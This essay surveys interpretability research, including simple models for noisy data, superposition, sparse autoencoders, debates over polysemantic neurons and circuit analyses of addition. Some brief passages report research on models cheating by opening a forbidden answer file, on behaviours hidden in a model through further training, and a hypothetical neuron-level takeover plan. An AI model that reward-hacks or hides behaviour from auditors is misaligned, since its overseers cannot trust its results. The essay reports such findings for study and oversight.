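*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds an account of how analysts respond to noise. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, so analysts choose a simpler kind of model, in which a larger share of the possible models performs nearly as well as the best one.

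This also explains why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that noise in real outcomes helps simple models compete with complex ones, but not when the simple model is trained to copy another model. The black box's answers contain no chance events, so every difference from them counts as an error. A team that fails to find a short explanation of its black box might still find a short model that predicts real outcomes equally well.

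### What reading a model can fix

The Pittsburgh pneumonia study shows another weakness in the trade-off claim: test accuracy can be the wrong way to compare models. The rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk would have passed any test on the hospital's records, because the asthma patients in the test set had also gone straight to intensive care. Higher accuracy on those records would have made the mistaken rule more convincing.

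In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution to the risk from each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables. Doctors can look at the contribution of asthma alone, see that it wrongly lowers the predicted risk, and correct it without changing the rest of the model. The model also counted heart disease and chest pain as lowering the risk, probably because those patients got fast treatment too.

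Rudin describes a network that learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. By reading the models, her team found and corrected errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did, and the most accurate models at the end were short.

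### Whether reoffending is too hard to predict

An obvious objection is that this task left little room for complex models to beat the short list of rules. About 45 per cent of the people in the Broward records faced a new charge, so always predicting "no" would be right about 55 per cent of the time. Every method in the comparison was right about 66 per cent of the time. If no method can do much better, a tie between simple and complex models is weak evidence of how they compare on problems where predictions can improve more.

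I think most of this objection has to be accepted.

The Broward result refutes the trade-off claim as a universal rule, but it can't show that readable models would be as accurate as complex ones on a more predictable task. Angelino and colleagues expect predictions to improve as the justice system collects more and better records. If that happens, complex models could become more accurate than simple ones.

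COMPAS asks 137 questions and courts have used it on more than a million people, so some people evidently thought the extra detail was useful. Many other high-stakes decisions also depend on forecasts of what a person will do years later. Such forecasts are noisy, which gives a short model its best chance of matching a complex one.

### Tables where black boxes win

Breiman's results fit the noise argument fairly well. On the diabetes data, even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time, and it beat the single tree by only 1.1 percentage points. The forest made few errors on letters and handwritten digits, where it beat the tree by 9 points and almost 11 points. The glass data doesn't fit, because both methods made many errors and the gap was still more than 8 points.

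These gaps may overstate how much accuracy a model loses by being readable. The trees came from an algorithm that picks one question at a time and never revises earlier choices, and Rudin says such methods can use 200 conditions where 5 would do. A better search might find a shorter, more accurate tree.

The black boxes have improved too. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in Nature that TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables, beat the best earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. They had trained it on millions of artificial tables, so it can predict the missing answers in a new table without further training. TabPFN is therefore a harder test for readable models than the forests that Angelino and colleagues used. The Broward records are small enough for it, but if the noise argument is right, it should predict reoffending only slightly better than a short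 rule list does, though it could do much better than one on cleaner data.

### Why images and language are different

A rule list for predicting reoffending can be short because people have already condensed the data into meaningful columns. In the Broward table, the "Prior offences" column summarises years of police and court records, and it means the same thing in every row. A pixel has no such fixed meaning. If a dog moves slightly to the left, nearly every pixel changes but the photograph still shows a dog, so no short list of rules about pixels will recognise it. Simple models are therefore much less accurate than good complex ones on photographs, and the Rashomon argument doesn't apply.

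Labels for photographs also contain little noise, since people nearly always agree on whether a picture shows a dog. When a complex model is better than a simple one, low noise makes the difference visible. It doesn't guarantee a difference, though, because almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

Short models don't do well on language, even though it is noisy in the sense that several words could usually come next. This is because no table has a column for every fact that text depends on, such as what balloons are made of. Developers also train language models on so much text that even small differences in loss are easy to measure.

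Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but argues that engineers can make vision networks partly readable without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare a new picture with familiar cases. Other researchers have tried to build readability into language models during training. Most of the networks people use today, however, were trained only to predict well, so anyone who wants to understand them has to start from the finished weights.

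## The cat-and-car neuron and whether large networks can be read

InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014, has a neuron called 4e:55, after its layer and position. In 2020 a team led by Chris Olah reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The team could not see what these had in common. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings, and 4e:55 became the standard example.

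*Curve Detectors*, by members of the same team, argues that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, people might be able to reverse-engineer a whole network. Polysemantic neurons make this harder, because an engineer who sees 4e:55 switch on can't tell whether the network has found a cat or a car. If a later neuron takes its input from 20 such neurons, each with two possible meanings, there are about a million combinations to consider.

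Other networks have similar neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one in ResNet50 that responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and argues that we shouldn't expect neurons to match concepts. An engineer could replace a layer's activations with mixtures of them and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, and the network's output would stay the same. This is like rotating the grid on a map, which changes every town's coordinates without moving any town. But each neuron applies its own activation function, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons.

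### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by having unrelated features share neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts stored in two neurons.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, have to record which of five things are in a picture, and their activations can be positive or negative. Each thing gets its own pair of activations, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon:

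| Thing in the picture | A | B | Reading for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Bread | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Car | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 |
| Tree | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 |

To check for a cat, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by its value in the cat row and adds the results to get a reading. It does the same for the other four things with their rows. When only one thing is present, its reading is 1 and the others are at most 0.31, so the next layer can always identify it by ignoring readings below 0.4.

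Pictures with several things in them can cause mistakes. If a picture contains a cat and a car, their activations add up to 0.19 for A and 0.59 for B. The readings for "cat" and "car" are then 0.19 each, but the reading for "bread" is 0.62, so the network detects bread and misses both the cat and the car.

How much this matters depends on how common the things are. If each appears in half of all pictures, independently of the others, the network misreads half of the pictures. If each appears in one picture in a hundred, it misreads about one in 2,000. Superposition is therefore worth the errors when features are rare, as most are. Few sentences, for example, are about balloons or the Titanic. A layer with thousands of neurons can also fit a great many directions that barely interfere with each other.

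In the table, neuron A is positive for cats, bread and trees, and negative for cars and boats. This grouping is arbitrary, because turning the pentagon would change which things share a neuron without making the network any better or worse. If large networks work this way, a label on a single neuron mostly describes an accident of training. A network that represents more things would also have to overlap more of them, which would support the complexity claim.

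### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. It instead used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set.

To make one, researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations in one layer. Call one such list of activations *x*. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list of features, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

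*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are grids of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss small:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first part penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations badly, and the second penalises it for using many features or using them strongly. Researchers choose *λ*, and a high value leaves few features active but gives a poor copy of the original activations.

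For the pentagon, the autoencoder could have five features. A cat produces activations of 1 and 0. The autoencoder calculates the five readings from these activations, subtracts 0.4 from each and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves 0.6 for "cat" and zero for the rest. It then multiplies the cat row by 0.6 and scales the result back to 1 and 0. In a real model, nobody knows the directions or how many there are, so the autoencoder has to find them from millions of recorded activations.

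People or other models then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In 2024 Anthropic announced it had found millions of features in one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts that when the researchers amplified this feature, the model brought up the bridge even in answers to unrelated questions. The feature therefore affected the model's behaviour and wasn't just active when bridges came up.

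### What the autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder never reproduces a network's activations perfectly. In June 2024 OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations. To measure what it left out, the researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. GPT-4 then performed like a model trained with about a tenth as much compute.

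The figure measures how much of GPT-4's ability the features fail to capture. The original model still works as before, so its users are unaffected. But the gap is a serious problem for someone checking the model for rare but dangerous behaviour, which could depend on the missing part. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

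### Why confidence fell in 2025

If the features are real parts of the model, repeating the process should find them again. In early 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. With a large autoencoder, only about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders also find features with plausible descriptions in language models that have random weights and so haven't learned anything.

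Barez and colleagues list further problems. Some features never activate, and others are duplicates. In a problem called absorption, a general feature fails to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with L might activate for "lamp" and "lemon" but not for "London", which has its own feature. Someone relying on the label "begins with L" would miss the exception.

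The method also disappointed on practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported trying to detect chatbot users who wanted help with something harmful. The team compared detectors built on autoencoder features with a logistic regression probe, a simple formula that reads the model's raw activations and learns from labelled examples. The probe worked very well, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where the autoencoder detectors did worse. The team decided to give autoencoders lower priority. Notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with staff from the interpretability company Goodfire, mention the same pattern for detecting false statements and personal data.

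A probe has an advantage here because it can use everything in the activations, including what an autoencoder loses. But it shows only that the information is present, not how the model computed it.

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team went further and announced that it was replacing its goal of reverse-engineering whole models with a "pragmatic" approach. It would start from specific safety problems, try the simplest method first, and judge its progress by results on measurable tasks. Other companies also use such tools. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Anthropic uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. He also describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and an answer file they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that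 adding a probe's signal to the reward sharply reduced cheating, though it has only tried this on models about 1/300 the size of the largest ones.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large models are complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that none of the parts has alone, and that such systems are hard to describe briefly. A model can take up a terabyte, and a description short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of it. They also say that years of work on visualising neurons, highlighting important pixels and tracing circuits had produced little of practical use. They recommend studying patterns spread across many neurons and how these relate to the model's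 behaviour, without trying to explain every part.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly doubted for fundamental reasons that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*. He hoped instead to break down how an AI reaches its answers into parts that people could follow.

The argument about size is weaker if someone only wants to look up one part of a model at a time. The argument from past failures is harder to dismiss, although the cause of those failures could have been poor methods or the networks themselves. The next challenge to the idea that networks are hopelessly tangled came from one of the people who had helped spread it.

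### The V shape

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 paper with Olah and is now at Goodfire, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He had opened the familiar grid of cat and car pictures for 4e:55 and this time spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. He decided it was a V shape, because a cat's face narrows to a point and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

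HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes reduce its activity. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

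It is easy to find something in common between almost any two things after the fact. Lipsticks and boars' tusks are both pointed, for example, but that shows nothing about the neuron in ResNet50. The pool table and the train make the V shape more convincing, because they are neither cats nor cars. An even better test would use pictures chosen in advance to separate the two readings, such as plain drawn Vs and cats seen from behind.

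Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the underlying feature they share. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the claim more modest. Someone who knows only about the V shape might expect 4e:55 to respond equally to any V, which the revised essay doesn't claim.

Cammarata also returned to a circuit from the 2020 paper, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The team thought the network was storing the car feature in these neurons so that later neurons could recover it, much as the next layer recovers a cat from the pentagon. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

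### How a neuron could acquire several meanings

Cammarata calls his alternative recursive generalization. A neuron begins by detecting one pattern and extends to related patterns during training, the way a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, even though each step in its development makes sense.

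In another language model he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, which contained "pr" words, and translated the Bengali. Hyperdimensional gives a more extreme hypothetical example, a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which turn out to be made in Italy.

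If a network runs short of neurons, unrelated things should begin to share neurons under superposition, whereas neurons should cover broader categories under recursive generalization. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second result. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

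The original InceptionV1 did have almost no easily interpreted neurons in its last layer, which he blames on its design. When he retrained the network with changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

This is striking evidence against the trade-off claim, because the changes that made the network readable were meant to help it learn. But it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and it comes from an image network that is tiny by current standards. The arithmetic of the pentagon still shows that superposition can work, so the disagreement is about how much trained networks use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in the same month as the essay, still describes polysemantic neurons as a pervasive problem in the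 best models.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata also examined language models, including Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In models of this kind a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two ends can have different roles. He calls them poles. In a preliminary audit, he and his colleagues estimated that:

- roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
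- about 7 per cent have two related jobs
- 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Some neurons have very specific functions. One tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version.

Counting poles gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons may have a different job at each pole.

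Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The audit's tools can also make a neuron with one job appear to have several. Because they covered only earlier text, they did not reveal that some of the Titanic neuron's supposedly unrelated activity came just before the word "boat". The essay treats the percentages as a rough guide and says that early reviewers had wanted a number.

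### Why 1.7 per cent and 70 per cent don't compare

In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as interpretable. In the new work he estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have one main meaning. With a sample of that size, the sampling error is probably no more than about four percentage points.

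But the two studies measured different things. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to guess the neuron's activity, token by token, on other text. To be among the 1.7 per cent, a neuron needed a description that accounted for about half of the variation in its activity. The new figure is based on whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron that responds only to dogs, but more strongly in some sentences than in others for no clear reason, could pass the new test despite failing the old one.

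The tools have also improved, and nobody can tell how much of the increase is due to better tools without applying both tests to the same neurons. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *I Can See Everything* about the larger jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which also involves a different model.

### Objections from other researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters because a broad enough description can make any neuron look as if it has one job. For example, "things made in Italy" would be a good description of a neuron that responded to most Italian products,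 but not of one that responded to only six.

He also worries that knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding. As the Hindustan Times describes his concern, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the worry is sound, because someone could label both neurons correctly and still not discover the plan.

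Non-specialists at OpenAI were among the most enthusiastic readers. One employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks about acquiring Goodfire or working with it. Those talks are a reason to give more weight to people with nothing to gain, though they don't make the findings wrong. Thezvi calls the essay an important update but says it doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved.

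### Later tests of neurons

The companion paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, came out on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another of Alibaba's models. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in its main groups of neurons on every run, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of what the neurons contribute therefore comes from their strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. This partly justifies ignoring weak activations when labelling a neuron, although a small average rise in loss could still hide a large effect on a rare task.

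They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text will rarely mention the Titanic. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate each neuron's activity, token by token, where it was strongly active. When they switched off a neuron and substituted the simulated values, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

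Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the others, and that the rest have only a few. This claim is more cautious than the title of Cammarata's essay and better supported.

Researchers outside Goodfire have reported similar results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If this holds generally, researchers can often avoid the autoencoder and the errors it adds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

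*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports mixed results for selected neurons on practical tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. So trained classifiers may remain the better choice for a known danger, while readable neurons may be more useful when an auditor doesn't know what to look for.

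### Naming a neuron and explaining a computation

Even a correct label for every neuron would leave out much of how a network works, because the labels wouldn't record which neurons affect each other or how strongly. Labels of 120 characters for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would take up about 37 megabytes, or 37 long books. A team could read that much, and a computer could search it instantly. The model's 1.5 billion weights would fill about 3,000 books of the same length.

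If 4e:55, the V-shape neuron, responds to both cats and cars, other neurons have to determine which one is in the picture, perhaps by detecting fur or wheels. To explain how InceptionV1 recognises a cat, researchers need to know which neurons do this and how later layers combine their signals. Researchers likewise understood the dot detector in the V4 model only once they saw how its filters worked together.

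What activates a neuron can also be a poor guide to what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both in a question about a password-cracking program and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output makes the word "John" more likely, which links the Gospel of John to the program, John the Ripper. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't include this link.

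Cammarata has come to think of neurons this way too, and says their role is often to control which signals pass through a region of the network. Tigges and colleagues likewise define a neuron's role by the neurons that activate it and those that use its output. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact. Breaking one neuron at a time, which worked for the hallway lamp, would therefore miss much of how a large model stores facts.

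Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron people understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He also expects larger models to be easier to read neuron by neuron, since their neurons are more specialised. If he is right, the complexity claim is wrong about the parts of a network, though it could still be right about the whole. He calls the idea that reading neurons might be most of what people need "highly speculative". That idea would be easier to test on a task with a known procedure, such as addition, where people can check whether the labelled parts together produce the answer.

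## Addition in a small network and in a large one

Researchers have worked out how a tiny transformer that only adds numbers gets its answers, and have partly worked out how a commercial language model that also does many other things adds them.

### A network that adds by going round a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The numbers start again at 0 after 112, as the hours start again after 12 on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37. Each of the two inputs can take 113 values, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. In the network's single layer, an attention step combines the two numbers and 512 neurons process the result. The network has about 227,000 weights.

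Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the sums and tested it on the rest. It quickly got the training sums right but did badly on the others, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 training steps, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that its activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They concluded that the network places each number on a circle. If *w* is a fixed angle, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, and the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*) gives its position. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network does this without measuring any angles, by combining the two positions according to a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

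cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

A cosine is highest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the top score. The numbers wrap round at 113 only if *w* is *k*/113 of a full turn, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores.

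### Working through 36 + 59

At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn, or 44.6 degrees. After leaving out whole turns, 36 is at 165.7 degrees and 59 is at 111.5 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.969 and 0.248 for 36, and −0.367 and 0.930 for 59. The identities give:

cosine of the sum = (−0.969 × −0.367) − (0.248 × 0.930) = 0.125

sine of the sum = (0.248 × −0.367) + (−0.969 × 0.930) = −0.992

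These are the cosine and sine of 277.2 degrees, which is where 95 sits on the circle. The table shows the scores of 95 and three wrong answers, counting all five frequencies equally (the trained network gives some of them more weight than others):

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 14 | Total for all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 96 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 103 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
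| 111 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone gives 95 and 103 nearly the same score, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to almost exactly one full turn. The other frequencies have different step sizes, so their waves don't all peak near 103, and its total drops. All the waves peak together only at 95, so every other wrong answer also has a lower total, and none scores higher than 111.

### Testing the account by removing parts

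Many formulas can fit a network's behaviour without describing how it works, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced those neurons with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and the accuracy didn't change. When they instead blocked the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

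The account also let Nanda and colleagues measure progress that the test scores did not show. During training, they tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them. The circular method grew steadily from about step 1,400 to step 9,400, while the loss on unseen sums barely moved. A training penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers, and the test score suddenly improved. The researchers could not, however, predict when the jump would come.

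### Other networks use other methods

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks that learn this task don't all learn the same method. They trained many transformers to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock, but some of their networks instead used a method they named the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if the circle were a pizza cut into slices. Its score for an answer *c* is

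|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second part is the Clock's score. The first part depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and it makes sums hard to tell apart when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the slices meet. The network compensates by using several circles with different step sizes. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. For this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

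The method a network learned depended on its design. Networks whose attention could adapt to the input tended to use the Clock, which requires multiplying the inputs together, and networks with fixed attention tended to use the Pizza. Some seemed to use both. Among the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles clearly enough to count as either. Others arranged them along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study.

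McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

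According to McCracken and colleagues, each neuron is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number that fits all the groups. They show that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in networks with up to four layers. This makes the variety of networks less worrying, but the general method doesn't describe how each network carries it out. An engineer who wanted to repair a Pizza network would still need to know about the midpoints.

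### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

Ablations show that an account of a network is roughly right, but not how much of the network it covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose the stricter test of using the account to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. A good account should allow a short proof of high accuracy.

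They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are almost 17 million possible inputs, so one can prove a network's accuracy without understanding it at all, by running every input. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of the network. The basic account is that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. The table gives the average results for three of the proofs:

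| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A fuller account of what each path does | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first because it checks only simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right about certain simple inputs, it must also be right about the more complicated input related to them. The third proof treats some parts of the network as simpler than they are and assumes the worst case wherever it ignores a detail. The guaranteed accuracy therefore drops to 70.2 per cent, although the network is almost always right. The guaranteed accuracy was usually higher when the simplified account was closer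 to the real network.

The method is hard to extend because it assumes the worst. A trained network contains small irregularities with no apparent pattern. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof can't assume this without a reason, and if it allows for all the small errors adding up, the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why the errors don't build up. This worry is more specific than Rao's theorem that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, because it would affect proofs about the inputs people care about.

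The measure doesn't quite match what people mean by understanding, either. "It looks for the biggest number and copies it" is a good explanation for a human reader, even if no short proof follows from it, and nobody can read a proof with two million steps. The test is still useful because an explanation that merely sounds right won't help anyone prove anything.

It also exposed a gap in the explanation of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, and Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the Pizza's behaviour by trying every input, but neither group had explained how the neurons turn their inputs into their outputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this step for Pizza networks in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). The area under a curve can be estimated by dividing it into thin rectangles and adding up their areas. In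 a Pizza network, each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total area is close to the score the network needs. The researchers used this explanation to set an upper bound on the neurons' error without running every input, and found the same structure in another 150 networks.

Several research teams needed about two years to fully explain the addition network, which can answer only 12,769 questions. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis required a lot of manual work.

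### Tracing one answer through Claude

Nobody has attempted anything so thorough for a large language model. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a less complete method, which traces how a model arrives at one answer to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

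The researchers began by training a second network to stand in for Claude's neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a very large set of features (30 million), but it predicts the neurons' output instead of rebuilding their activations. Replacing the neurons with this network gives a substitute model whose steps are easier to label.

They then run a prompt and draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what influenced the answer. It contains the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible answers, with an arrow wherever one of these adds to another. An arrow's strength is the amount it adds, so a reader can work backwards from the answer. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers keep only the most important ones, which typically removes nine tenths of the items in the graph and reduces the behaviour it explains by a fifth. People then sort the hundreds of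 remaining items into groups by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, and Claude itself could work differently. To check, the researchers change the strength of a group of features inside Claude and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

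The estimate can be rough, because a range of 90 to 100 is enough to identify 95 if the last digit is right. The last digit has to be exact, but there are only a hundred pairs of digits to learn. Lindsey and colleagues describe the features that handle these pairs as a lookup table.

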